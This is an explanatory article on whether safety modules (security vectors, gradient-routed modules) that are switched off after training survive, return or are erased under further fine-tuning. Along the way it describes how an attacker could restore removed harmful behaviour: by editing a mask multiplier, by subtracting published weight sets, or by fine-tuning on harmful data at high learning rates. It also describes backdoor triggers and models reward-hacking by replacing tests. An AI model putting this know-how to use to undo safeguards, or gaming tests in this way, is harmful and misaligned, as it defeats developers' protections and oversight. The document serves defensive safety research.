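# Whether safety modules switched off after training can be reactivated or erased by further fine-tuning

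## What a switched-off module is and what later training may do to it

Some methods for making language models safer confine an unwanted behaviour or dangerous knowledge to a separate set of parameters, called the module. Developers train the model with the module in place and switch it off before the model goes into use. The remaining parameters are the base model. Users often train a released model further on their own data, which can change the base model, the module or how well the two work together. The behaviour or knowledge may then return, or the module may stop working for people who still want to use it.

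A company that adapts its chat model to customers' data can first train a small add-on, called an adapter, on a hundred harmful requests with answers that comply. It then attaches the adapter, locks its values and trains the model on a customer's file, which contains some harmful answers among the useful material. Because the adapter already supplies the harmful answers, the model makes few errors on those examples, and they change it very little. The company then detaches the adapter and hands over the model. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2024) built this arrangement in *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models* and called such adapters security vectors. Their tests end once the adapter is off, so they don't cover a customer who later trains the model again without it.

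### Parameters, adapters and three ways to switch a module off

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) using a very large set of numbers called parameters, most of which are stored in tables called weight matrices. Training measures the error of the predictions (the loss), calculates how small changes to each parameter would affect it (the gradient), and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce it. Fine-tuning repeats this procedure on a trained model with new data. If fine-tuning can change every parameter, it produces a second model as large as the first, which for OpenAI's GPT-3 means another 175 billion numbers.

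Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper procedure that also makes the change detachable. They freeze the original matrix W₀ and add to it the product of two narrow matrices, B and A. For an input x the layer then computes

h = W₀x + BAx

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r is much smaller than d or k, and training changes only A and B. A square GPT-3 matrix with 12,288 rows holds about 151 million numbers, while its A and B at rank 4 together hold about 98,000. In one GPT-3 configuration, the file for a new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Anyone who has the adapter can add BA to the stored W₀ and later subtract it to recover the original matrix.

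A LoRA adapter is one form a module can take. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) add new neurons to every layer of an existing model. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instead reserve a small part of the model from the start. In their larger model, this part consists of 64 of each layer's 4,096 neurons and one of its 32 attention heads (the components that carry information from one position in a text to another).

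Masking switches a module off by multiplying its output by zero. The weights stay where they are. In the design that Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) present in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a layer's output is a sum over its parts E₁ to E_N, each with a switch m that stands at 1 or 0:

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

The first part belongs to the base model, and its switch is always set to 1. Zeroing, which Shilov and colleagues use, overwrites the module's weights with zeros. This removes the module's content from that copy of the model but leaves the empty neurons in the architecture. Deleting removes the weights altogether, as when a developer discards an adapter and ships the model without it. Right after the module is switched off, a user could not tell which method the developer had chosen. Papers often use "ablate" for any of these methods,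 so readers have to check each time whether the weights still exist.

### Behaviour to keep out, knowledge to hold back

Security vectors are meant to keep a behaviour out of the base model, as is the method in *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026). They train a LoRA adapter on an undesired trait such as sycophancy or hate speech, freeze it while a second adapter learns a task from data that shows both the trait and something worth learning, and then discard the trait adapter. The second adapter stays in use, so it counts as part of the base model. Ward and colleagues address reward hacking, in which a model trained by trial and reward earns the reward in a way its developers did not intend, for instance by replacing a programming test with one that always passes. A monitor flags some of these attempts, and flagged attempts update only the module. Using an example's label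 to decide which parameters it may update is called gradient routing.

Shilov and colleagues, and Roland and colleagues, use gradient routing to separate knowledge by subject. The module is meant to learn a subject such as biology, virology or cybersecurity, while the base model learns everything else. The developer has good reason to keep a virology module, because a vaccine laboratory could use it. Shilov and colleagues propose keeping two versions of a model, one with the knowledge and one without, while Roland and colleagues propose running a single model and switching its modules on or off depending on the user.

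A module's purpose affects what happens to it after it is switched off. A module that absorbed sycophancy is no longer needed once training ends, so its developer loses nothing by destroying it. A virology module is still valuable, and the convenient way to withhold it from most users is to mask it, which leaves it intact.

### Reactivation, relearning, erasure and leakage

A module is reactivated when its stored parameters take effect again. For example, an engineer can reactivate a masked virology module by changing its switch from 0 to 1. Roland and colleagues did this gradually in a model with 800 million parameters, without training it or changing any other number. As they raised the module's weight from 0 to 1, the model's performance on virology texts rose nearly to that of a model trained on all the data, while its performance on general text did not change. Whether further training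 alone could reactivate a module depends on whether any gradient reaches the dormant part.

In relearning, the behaviour returns while the module stays off, because other parameters have learned it. If the customer in the opening example fine-tunes the delivered model on a new batch of harmful answers, the model may start to comply with harmful requests. The old adapter is not involved and may no longer exist.

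A module has been erased if switching it on after further training no longer produces the behaviour. Suppose a provider masks a virology module, trains the base model for months on legal documents, then restores the module for a hospital and finds that its answers are poor. This can happen even if the module's weights haven't changed, because BA was trained to work with W₀ and the provider is now adding it to a different matrix. Erasure is a defect in a module that a provider sells access to, though it would be no loss to anyone if the module were full of harmful answers.

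Leakage happens earlier, during the original training, when some of the behaviour meant for the module settles in the base model. An encyclopaedia article labelled as medicine may contain three paragraphs of bacteriology, and the base model learns from them because the label does not identify them. Shilov and colleagues measured this effect in a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They withheld the label from a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens. After zeroing, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. They define leakage as the ratio of the second number to the first, here a little under 0.007. Their measure covers only what enters through unlabelled examples, which is narrower than leakage in the general sense.

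A finding about one of these outcomes is weak evidence about the others. Zhou and colleagues show that little harmful behaviour has leaked into the base model when the adapter is removed, but this result does not show how the model would respond to new harmful data. Their control runs are, if anything, discouraging, because the original chat model refused harmful requests just as reliably until it was trained on a hundred harmful examples. Roland and colleagues report that their model, with a module off, resists relearning about as well as one never trained on the subject, yet switching the module back on fully restores the model's knowledge of the subject. They have no result on erasure. They write that they do not know how later stages such as instruction tuning would affect the separation, and that these could strengthen or weaken it.

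### Who can do what

Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, distinguish attackers by their access to the model. In the black-box setting, the attacker submits data to a fine-tuning service and pays the provider to train the model. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the weights, through an open release or theft, and can alter the architecture, the training objective and the way the model runs. Rosati and colleagues assume that the attacker in both settings cannot afford to train a large model from scratch.

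The provider has more control than either. It can keep the module on its own servers, decide whether to attach it while training on a customer's data, and reject the data altogether. A customer can't switch a masked module back on unless the service offers that option, and so has to rely on relearning. The provider can make relearning harder by attaching a security vector during the customer's training run.

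Nobody can make a holder of open weights attach a protective adapter before training, and someone who wants harmful answers will leave it off. If the published file contains a masked module, the holder can switch it on by editing a multiplier, with no data or training, so masking gives no protection in an open release. Roland and colleagues suggest that developers could ablate dual-use modules before publishing a model's weights. This works only if developers zero or delete the modules, but in the paper's experiments "ablate" means setting a switch to 0.

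Deleting the module prevents anyone from reattaching it, as long as no copy gets out. An adapter can be a very small file, so it is easy to store and steal, and anyone who has it and the matching base model can attach it again. Publishing the weights both with and without the adapter merged in would also let people recover the module by subtracting one set from the other. Without access to the module, someone with the open weights would have to train the model to relearn what the module did, and the difficulty then depends on how much training that takes.

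### How researchers measure the result

Researchers usually measure unwanted behaviour by having a second language model judge the answers. Zhou and colleagues have GPT-3.5 rate each answer to a harmful request from 1 to 5, and report the average (the harmful score) and the share of answers rated 5 (the harmful rate). Direct fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples raised the harmful score of Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, from 1.00 to 4.28 on their main test set, with a harmful rate of 73%. Ward and colleagues can count cheating directly when it leaves a trace in program code. Their 8-billion-parameter model replaced the test in up to 38% of its attempts with the module on, and hacking of every type fell almost to zero when the module was off. These scores depend on the questions asked, so a trait may survive in contexts that the test set leaves out.

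To measure knowledge, researchers mostly report the model's loss on texts about the removed subject. A high loss means that the model predicts those texts badly. Loss takes little compute to measure, but it needs careful interpretation. A model can score badly after a module is zeroed merely because it gives the relevant words extremely low probabilities. To correct for this, Shilov and colleagues train a small adjustment to the model's output before they measure loss. They also acknowledge that loss may not reflect what a model can do in practice, and that their models were too small for meaningful results on tests of dangerous capabilities.

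Each further reduction in loss takes more computation than the one before, so equal differences in loss don't represent equal amounts of learning. Roland and colleagues therefore convert loss into a compute ratio. They train an ordinary model on all the data and record its loss throughout. The ratio is the fraction of its training compute that this model had used when its loss matched that of the model under test. A ratio of 1 means the tested model matches the finished ordinary model. Their reactivated virology module reached about 0.98. Removing a subject does not bring the ratio down to 0, because a model that has never seen virology papers can still predict much of their grammar and general vocabulary.

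Relearning effort is the data or training needed to bring the behaviour back to a stated level. Shilov and colleagues measured how much training it took to reach a fixed level. A model from which a conventional unlearning method had removed biology returned to the ordinary model's loss after 50 steps, or 13 million tokens of biology. Roland and colleagues instead trained on a fixed amount of data, 512 text sequences or about half a million tokens, and measured how much of the behaviour returned. A model that resists half a million tokens of retraining may not resist 13 million. Rosati and colleagues advise testing with as much data as possible and across a wide range of learning rates (the size of each training step), because a defence that holds at one setting may fail at another. They call resistance strong if no amount of training takes the model past a chosen threshold of harmfulness,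 and weak if passing that threshold takes at least a certain number of steps.

Any capable model can learn a subject from enough new text, so weak resistance is the realistic aim for a removed module. Studies of removed knowledge therefore compare their models with one trained on data filtered to exclude the subject. If the model with the module removed relearns the subject no faster than the filtered one learns it, there is little sign that anything useful stayed behind in the base model. Riché and colleagues use a similar reference for behaviour, a model trained on a clean version of the task data that shows only the desired trait.

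## What gradient descent does to a module that is switched off

Gradient descent changes a parameter in proportion to the error in the model's output and to how much a small change in that parameter would affect the output. Because a module that is switched off has no effect on the output, gradient descent leaves its parameters unchanged. If the module is on, it can remove the error, and then there is no error left to cause changes in the rest of the model.

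A model with a single base weight is enough to work out what follows. It is an illustration made up for the purpose and does not come from any of the papers. Its output is

f = w·x + m·s·x

where w is the base weight, s is the module's weight and m is the switch, 1 for on and 0 for off. The loss for a target t is ½(f − t)². The input x is always 1. An output of 1 stands for a fully harmful answer and an output of 0 for a harmless one. The gradients are then

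gradient on w = f − t

gradient on s = m·(f − t)

Each training step subtracts the gradient times a step size, here 0.1.

### Training with the module attached

To protect the base model, a developer starts with w = 0, s = 1 and m = 1, and holds s fixed. A customer's harmful example has a target of 1. The output is already 1, so the error is zero and w does not change, however often the customer repeats the example. When the developer later sets m to 0, the output is 0, as it was before training. The security vectors of Zhou and colleagues protect a model in this way.

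The module protects the base model only to the extent that it imitates the harmful data. With s = 0.9, the output starts at 0.9, and w rises to close the gap, reaching 0.065 after ten steps and approaching 0.1 with further training. This leakage stays in the base model after the developer removes the module. A language model always leaves some gap because it never gives the next token a probability of exactly 1.

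### Training with the module off

Suppose the developer has masked the module, so that m = 0 while s is still 1, and someone trains the model on the harmful target. The gradient on s is the error times zero at every step, so s stays at 1. The weight w learns as fast as it would in a model that never had a module. Each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so after n steps w = 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.65 after ten steps and 0.88 after twenty. By then the behaviour has largely returned through relearning, with the module still off.

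If the developer switches the module back on after those ten steps, the output is 1.65, because the base model and the module now both supply the behaviour. With longer training, the output would approach 2.

Harmless training with the module off changes neither weight, because the target is 0 and the output is already 0. Switching the module back on therefore restores the harmful output in full, however many steps the training lasted.

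Relearning takes fewer steps if some of the behaviour has leaked into the base model. In this example, the base weight reaches 0.9 in 22 steps from w = 0, 21 steps from w = 0.1, and 16 steps from w = 0.5. A tenth of the behaviour left in the base model therefore saves an attacker only one step, while half of it saves six, or about a quarter of the total.

A masked module receives zero gradient in a network of any size, because every gradient that reaches it is multiplied by m, which is 0. Further training alone therefore cannot reactivate the module unless it can change m itself. In the small model, the gradient on m is s·(f − t), which is −1 at the start of the harmful run. If the developer has left m trainable, the first step raises it from 0 to 0.1, and by the end of training the module supplies about half of the harmful output.

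Masking and deleting are separate operations in common software. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, which covers a widely used library for running language models, lists one command that disables adapters and another that deletes them.

### Training the behaviour away with the module on

A developer may also leave the module on and train the model to stop producing the behaviour. The run starts from w = 0, s = 1 and m = 1, and the target is now 0. If training can change both weights, they receive the same gradient, so they fall by the same amount at each step and s stays 1 above w. Training stops when w + s = 0, at w = −0.5 and s = 0.5. The output is then harmless, but the module still has half of its original value, which the base model's weight cancels.

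The outcome changes if the developer freezes one of the weights:

| Weights that training changes | Final w | Final s | Output, module on | Output, module off | Output of the final module on the original base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only w | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Only s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three runs count as erasure, but only the run that trains s alone deletes the behaviour. When only w changes, the module is unchanged, and anyone who kept a copy of the original base model can attach the module to it and get the full harmful output. Testing the final model with the module on would not distinguish the runs, because the output is 0 in every case. To check whether the behaviour is gone, a developer also has to test the module on the original base model.

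Cancelling also harms the base model, because once w has moved to −1 to offset the module, detaching the module leaves an output of −1, which overshoots the harmless target. This could happen to harmless examples in a protected fine-tuning run if the module changed the model's answers to them. Zhou and colleagues therefore train security vectors to leave the model's output on unrelated data unchanged.

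An engineer can train a protective adapter by accident. According to the *PEFT documentation* for Hugging Face's adapter library, the command that activates an adapter also makes it trainable, and the user has to add a few lines of code to prevent this. An engineer who forgets those lines will train the adapter along with the base model while believing that only the base model is changing.

### Zeroing a module with two layers

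A module with only one weight would recover from zeroing. If the developer sets s to 0 and leaves the switch at 1, the gradient on s is the full error, and s starts learning at once. Most real modules, however, pass their input through at least two sets of weights in a row. A neuron has incoming and outgoing weights, and a LoRA adapter has the matrices A and B. The smallest module of this kind has the output b·a·x, and its gradients at x = 1 are

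gradient on a = b·(f − t)

gradient on b = a·(f − t)

If a and b are both 0, both gradients are 0 whatever the target. Random variation between batches does not help, because it changes only the error, which is still multiplied by zero. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) studies almost the same two-weight model and treats a network with a neuron removed as an invariant set, meaning a region that gradient descent cannot leave. Gradient descent can still change the base weight w, so zeroing a and b does not prevent relearning elsewhere in the model.

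If the developer instead zeroes b and leaves a at 1, the module's output is still 0, and no test of the model's answers could distinguish the two cases. But the gradient on b is now the full error. With w held at 0 and a harmful target of 1, the first step raises b to 0.1. a also changes from the second step onward, and after ten steps the module's output is 0.76.

Engineers normally start a new LoRA adapter this way. They want BA to be zero so that training begins from the unchanged model, but if both matrices were zero, the gradients would remain zero and nothing would be learned, as *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (2024) explains. They therefore usually set B to zero and fill A with random numbers, an approach *Stable-LoRA* (2026) also describes. Training still starts slowly because, as *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) points out, setting one matrix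 to zero makes the other's gradient vanish at first.

A developer who sets only B to zero in a harmful adapter therefore leaves the adapter ready to train. It may even relearn the harmful behaviour faster than a new adapter would learn it, because training has already shaped its A to pick out the inputs that mattered for that behaviour, while a new adapter's A is random. We can't tell from a two-weight example whether this happens.

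The all-zero state is a saddle point, where the loss is flat but falls in some directions nearby. *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA* (2026) also finds, in a mathematical analysis of LoRA training, that the adapter stalls at this point. Training does not stall in the same way when the values are small but not zero. With a = b = 0.01, w fixed at 0 and a target of 1, both weights grow by about 10% a step at first, and the module eventually recovers. If w is also trained, it makes up the difference from the target long before that, and a and b settle below 0.03. In a model where everything is trainable, an almost empty module may therefore stay almost empty because the base model learns the behaviour first.

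A neuron computes b·σ(a·x + c), where c is a bias (a constant added to the input) and σ is the nonlinear activation function. The argument for exact zeros requires the neuron's inner value, σ(a·x + c), to be 0 when a is 0, so both c and σ(0) must be 0. The common activation functions ReLU and GELU are 0 at 0. The older sigmoid function is 0.5 there, so b would receive a gradient. A nonzero bias can have the same effect, so it matters that Shilov and colleagues zero the hidden biases of their reserved neurons along with the weights. An attention head also receives no gradient if its value and output matrices are both zero and it has no biases, because every gradient inside the head then contains a factor of zero.

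### Weight decay

A masked module can still change without receiving any gradient. Many training runs use weight decay, in which the optimizer, the software that turns gradients into updates, shrinks weights a little at every step to keep them from growing large. *Source code for torch.optim.adamw*, from the widely used neural network training library PyTorch, shows how this works in AdamW, a common optimizer for language models. Each step first subtracts from the weight the product of the learning rate, the decay setting and the weight itself.

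*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical decay setting for language models. At a constant learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, each step then multiplies a dormant weight by 1 − 0.00003. After 10,000 steps the remaining fraction is

(1 − 0.00003)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.741

so the weight has lost about 26% of its value. A LoRA adapter loses more, because both of its matrices shrink. Their product falls to 0.741², or 0.549, a loss of about 45%. The learning rate matters just as much as the decay setting. At 0.006, the peak rate that Shilov and colleagues used to train their Wikipedia model, a dormant weight would lose 26% in only 500 steps.

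Decay of this kind weakens a module by shrinking all its weights by the same factor, so someone who knows the settings can multiply them by 1.35 to recover the originals. It also weakens a behaviour that training has cancelled. In the run that ended at w = −0.5 and s = 0.5, continued training with decay would shrink both values, to about −0.37 and 0.37 after 10,000 steps. Over a long enough run, both would approach zero, erasing the cancelled behaviour.

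All this assumes that the optimizer still handles the dormant module. According to PyTorch's *torch.optim.Optimizer.zero_grad*, the optimizer takes a step for a parameter whose gradient is 0 but skips a parameter that has no gradient. If the program runs the module and multiplies its output by zero, PyTorch calculates a gradient of 0 and the decay continues. If the program bypasses the module, or the developer froze it before training, PyTorch calculates no gradient, so the weights stay the same as long as the program clears old gradients in PyTorch's default way, which removes them instead of setting them to 0.

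Optax, an optimizer library for the JAX framework, also scales the decay by the learning rate and lets the user exempt chosen parameters from it. Optax has a separate function that sets every update to zero, for modules that must not change at all.

Freezing also prevents a smaller drift caused by the optimizer. Adam and AdamW keep running averages of past gradients, which can move a weight even when its current gradient is zero, according to a reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Does optimizer skip update of parameters with requires_grad=False?* If a module had received a long series of identical gradients just before the developer masked it, AdamW's default settings would then move each weight by a total of about nine times the learning rate, which is less than 0.003 at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. A new fine-tuning run starts with these averages at zero, so it doesn't have this drift.

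The older Adam optimizer can do far more damage than AdamW. If the user turns on weight decay, PyTorch adds the decay term to the gradient before Adam divides the gradient by its own typical size. For a dormant weight the decay term is the entire gradient, so the division cancels out the decay setting. In a new run the weight shrinks at first by about the full learning rate per step. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, a weight of 0.02 would lose most of its value within about a hundred steps. Loshchilov and Hutter's *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017), which introduced AdamW, pointed out that weights with large gradients shrink relatively little under Adam. Dormant weights get no gradient from the loss, so they shrink the most. A developer who plans to restore a masked module later needs to know which optimizer the training run used, and the simplest precaution is to keep a copy of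 the module elsewhere.

### Shared features, interaction and size

The base weight in the example serves only one behaviour, but in a language model the same neurons help answer many kinds of question, so harmless data can alter weights that a harmful behaviour also uses. The size of an update is therefore a poor guide to what the model has learned. When Shilov and colleagues measured gradients in their English and Spanish model, Spanish text produced gradients on the base parameters almost as large as those from English text, although very little Spanish leaked into those parameters. They suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size. The example can't fully show this because its single base weight can only go up or down.

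Shared features may also make relearning much faster than the example implies. In the example, the speed depends only on the remaining gap, so a model that has cancelled a behaviour relearns it no faster than one that never had it. Real models can relearn a cancelled behaviour much faster than they would learn a new one. The conventionally unlearned model that regained biology after 50 steps probably still contained most of what it needed.

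The example also adds the module's output to the base model's, so neither affects how the other works. This changes as soon as there are adapters in two successive layers. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of LoRA* (2025) writes the combined effect of two such layers as

(W₂ + B₂A₂)(W₁ + B₁A₁)

When two successive layers each have an adapter, multiplying out their combined weights gives terms in which each adapter is multiplied by the base weights of the other layer. For example, suppose each weight is a single number, with both base weights equal to 1 and both adapters equal to 0.5. For an input of 1, the base model's output is 1 and the adapters add 1.25. If later training changes the base weights to 2 in the first layer and 0.5 in the second, the base model's output is still 1, but the adapters now add 1.5. The module's effect has changed even though its own weights have not, and tests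 of the base model alone show no change. Activation functions between the layers make such changes harder to predict.

In the cancelled case, the correction splits evenly between w and s because there is one weight on each side. With 99 base weights that all receive the same input, the change to each of the 100 weights would make up a hundredth of the correction, and the module would keep 99% of its value. A small adapter on a large model might therefore survive training that seems to have removed its behaviour. The actual split also depends on how strongly each weight affects the output and on each part's learning rate, so it has to be measured.

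## Security vectors and their protection during fine-tuning

The security vectors method keeps the module frozen while fine-tuning changes the rest of the model. Zhou and colleagues proposed it in November 2023, in the first version of their paper. The final version, published in 2024, also covers hallucination (false statements presented as fact) and changes how the module is trained.

### Three stages

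The provider first trains a LoRA adapter on a hundred harmful requests with compliant answers, while the model's own weights stay frozen. Zhou and colleagues took their examples from Anthropic's Red Team dataset, a collection of conversations in which people tried to make language models misbehave. They trained a rank-64 adapter for ten passes over the examples.

The provider then attaches the adapter, freezes it and trains only the model's own weights on a customer's file. The adapter leaves little error to correct on the harmful examples. It doesn't reduce the error on useful examples, such as a question about an invented person that the model has to answer in a fixed format, so the base model learns from them as usual. After training, the provider removes the adapter and delivers the model.

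### Fitting a module to a base model that moves

The adapter learned to produce harmful answers in combination with the original weights W₀, but training on the customer's useful examples is meant to change those weights. If the adapter then imitates the harmful answers less well, errors on the harmful examples reappear and the base model starts to learn from them.

Zhou and colleagues prepare the adapter for this with a min-min objective:

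min over θ of the average over harmful examples of [ min over θₛ of L( f(X; θ; θₛ), Y ) ]

Here θ is the base weights, θₛ is the adapter's weights, and L is the loss of the model's prediction f on request X with harmful answer Y. Both minimizations lower the same loss. For the first 80% of the steps, only the adapter trains. After that, each step on the base weights comes with three steps on the adapter. The steps on the base weights simulate harmful fine-tuning, so the adapter learns to keep the harmful loss low while those weights change. The idea comes from Huang and colleagues (2021), who added noise to images to make them useless as training data.

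This simulated fine-tuning is short. Training on 100 examples in batches of 32 takes about four steps per pass, or forty over ten passes, and only about the last eight steps include changes to the base model. In the paper's largest test on harmful data alone, fine-tuning on 1,000 examples for five passes takes about 160 steps. The simulation also uses only harmful data, while a customer's useful data may change the base model in other ways.

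The final version of the paper adds a second objective:

min over θₛ of KL( f(X; θ), f(X; θ; θₛ) )

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how much the model's predicted probabilities on 200 ordinary instructions differ with and without the adapter, and training keeps this difference small. Without this term, the adapter could also change the model's answers to harmless questions, and the base model might then learn too little from the useful data or learn to cancel the adapter's effect.

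Zhou and colleagues tested each part by leaving it out. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, the version of Meta's model without chat training, on a hundred harmful examples mixed with LIMA, a set of instructions with good answers. The harmful scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, come from their main test set, and MT-Bench measures helpfulness in conversation.

| Training | Harmful score | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
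| No security vector | 4.20 | 5.40 |
| Full method | 1.97 | 5.69 |
| Without the min-min step | 2.66 | 5.20 |
| Without the KL term | 1.04 | 4.20 |

The paper gives two different harmful rates for the full method in this setting, so the scores are more reliable to compare. Even without the min-min step, the adapter prevents most of the harm. A fixed module can therefore stay useful after the base model's weights have changed, at least over a run of this length. Rehearsal improves the protection.

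This evidence is indirect because the harmful score measures how much the base model learned while the adapter was attached. Zhou and colleagues did not reattach the adapter to the fine-tuned model to see whether it still produced harmful answers, which would have tested erasure directly.

The model without the KL term also did worst on MT-Bench, so its harmful score is probably very low because it barely learned to follow instructions of any kind, including harmful ones.

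### Results of the original tests

The table below gives the harmful rate, which is the share of answers with the worst rating, averaged over three test sets. The sets cover general harmful requests, hateful speech and controversial topics. Zhou and colleagues removed the adapter before these tests.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Without security vector | With security vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 10 examples of an "absolutely obedient agent" | 60% | 0% |
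| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 harmful examples | 47% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1,000 harmful examples | 55% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 invented personal profiles | 4% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B | LIMA | 18% | 12% |
| Llama-2-7B | LIMA and 100 harmful examples | 54% | 24% |
| Llama-2-7B | LIMA and 1,000 harmful examples | 61% | 25% |

The protection was almost complete on the chat model and did not stop it from learning the new task. When the fine-tuning file mixed the profiles with 1,000 harmful examples, the protected model reproduced every profile exactly, while the unprotected model reproduced 97% of them. The obedient-agent examples contain no harmful requests. They give the model a new name and a directive to carry out any instruction. After training on them, the protected model took on the name but still refused to explain how to shoplift.

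Llama-2-7B had no safety training, but Zhou and colleagues first trained it on a hundred benign examples to give it a safe starting point. With the security vector, the harmful rate was 12% after training on LIMA alone and 25% after training on LIMA plus 1,000 harmful examples, so some of the harmful behaviour had leaked into the base model. Zhou and colleagues call these results comparable to the 18% from ordinary training on LIMA without the vector. They also note that a security vector is not designed to remove harmful behaviour that a model already has.

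The paper's appendices show that the protection depends closely on how well the adapter can imitate the customer's data. A rank-1 adapter was enough against 100 harmful examples, but against 1,000 the chat model's harmful rate reached 25%, compared with 10% at rank 8 and 0% at rank 32. The adapter's training data also matters. Zhou and colleagues trained one adapter on AdvBench, a dataset in which every harmful answer opens with nearly the same words. When they used it to protect the chat model from 100 more varied examples, the harmful rate on general requests reached 29%, compared with 73% with no protection and 0% with an adapter trained on varied data. An adapter trained on hallucinations gave only slight protection against harmful examples.

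The results also held for two other chat models. Fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's rate of harmful responses from 6% to 82% without protection, but the rate was 5% with protection. Qwen-7B-Chat reached 86% unprotected and 2% protected.

### After the adapter is gone

Neither the main text nor the appendices describe any fine-tuning after the adapter is detached, but the training rule gives a fairly clear prediction of how a delivered model would respond to new harmful data. Because the model refuses harmful requests, its error on a new harmful example is large again, and there is no adapter to reduce it. Neither the min-min objective nor the KL term trains the base model to resist later training. It should therefore relearn the behaviour about as easily as the original chat model learned it, as in the one-weight example. The first row of the table suggests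 that this could take little training, since ten examples over five passes took the original model from 0% to 60%. If some harmful behaviour has leaked into the base model, relearning could take even less.

The provider could reattach the adapter for each new fine-tuning run. The adapter would then have to work with a base model already fine-tuned for one customer, and Zhou and colleagues did not test repeated use.

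### A test at higher learning rates

*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) provides an independent test of security vectors by comparing them with its own defence. That defence trains a model so that its internal activations on harmful text resemble random noise, which leaves less information for later fine-tuning to use. It is meant for open releases, where the developer cannot control the attacker's training. The comparison includes security vectors even though they require the provider to control the training run.

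The attacks fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, a dataset that covers 14 kinds of harm. A classifier scored the model's answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1. Before the attack, the model scored 0.05.

| Learning rate | Harmful examples | No defence | Security vectors | Representation noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
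| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.12 |

The security vector still protected the model at the lowest learning rate when the attack used ten times as much data, but most of the protection was lost at the highest rate. In a second experiment, which trained the model to continue toxic text, protection also weakened at higher rates, but less. The protected model's toxicity score was 0.16 at the lowest rate and about 0.35 at the two higher ones. The unprotected model scored above 0.7 at those two rates.

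Larger steps could weaken the protection by turning the same small remaining error into a larger change, or by moving the base model further from the weights the adapter was trained with. The second explanation would make the min-min step especially important, but Rosati and colleagues do not report how well the adapter kept imitating the harmful data during the attack, so we can't use the table to distinguish between the two explanations.

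Rosati and colleagues also did not fully test the original method. They describe their security vector as a LoRA adapter trained on harmful data and kept frozen during the attack, but they don't mention the min-min step, which is designed for a base model whose weights change. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned with a different nominal learning rate, 10⁻³, using the optimizer Adafactor. The same nominal rate can produce very different step sizes in different optimizers, so it's hard to say where their runs would fall in this table. The test does show that a provider can't assume a frozen adapter will protect a model at every training setting.

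### A honeypot for poisoned data

A security vector requires the provider to have harmful examples similar to the customer's before training starts. In *Setting the Trap*, Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) avoided this requirement with a module they called a honeypot, which learns the unwanted behaviour from the customer's file.

They targeted backdoor attacks on text classifiers. An attacker adds a trigger, such as the meaningless word "bb", to a small share of the training texts and gives all those texts the same label. The trained classifier works normally unless a text contains the trigger, in which case it outputs the attacker's label.

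Tang and colleagues found that the lowest layers of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, carry enough information to recognize such triggers but too little to judge, for instance, whether a film review is favourable. They therefore attached a small second classifier to the output of the first layer. It learns the trigger quickly and the real task poorly. Its loss on an example is

(1 − f^q) / q

where f is the probability that the honeypot gives to the example's label and q is 0.5. The gradient of this loss is the usual gradient multiplied by f^q. An example that the honeypot already predicts with a probability of 0.81 therefore counts with a weight of 0.9, and one at 0.04 with a weight of 0.2. This pushes the honeypot further towards the easy examples, most of which are poisoned.

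The honeypot trains alone for one pass over the data, and then the main classifier trains alongside it. For each example, the program divides the honeypot's loss by the main classifier's recent average loss. If the ratio is below 0.1, the example is suspiciously easy for the honeypot, and the main classifier skips it. After training, the developer removes the honeypot.

On a dataset of film reviews in which 5% of the examples were poisoned, an undefended RoBERTa model gave the attacker's label every time the trigger appeared. With the honeypot, it did so 6.6% of the time for a trigger word and 7.7% for a trigger sentence. Subtler triggers worked more often, at 21% when the attacker had rewritten texts in a biblical style and 23% when the trigger was a sentence structure. The best earlier defence in the comparison left both of these rates at around 60%. Accuracy on clean reviews fell by about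 one or two percentage points. Tang and colleagues also tried attacks meant to make poisoned examples harder for the honeypot to learn, and a combination of three such methods succeeded 25% of the time.

The defence against trigger words worked well with the honeypot on any layer up to layer 3, but became weaker from layer 4 upwards, where poisoned and clean examples differ less. Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 raised the attack's success rate to 35%, because some poisoned examples got through. With a threshold of 0.8, accuracy on clean reviews fell to 67%.

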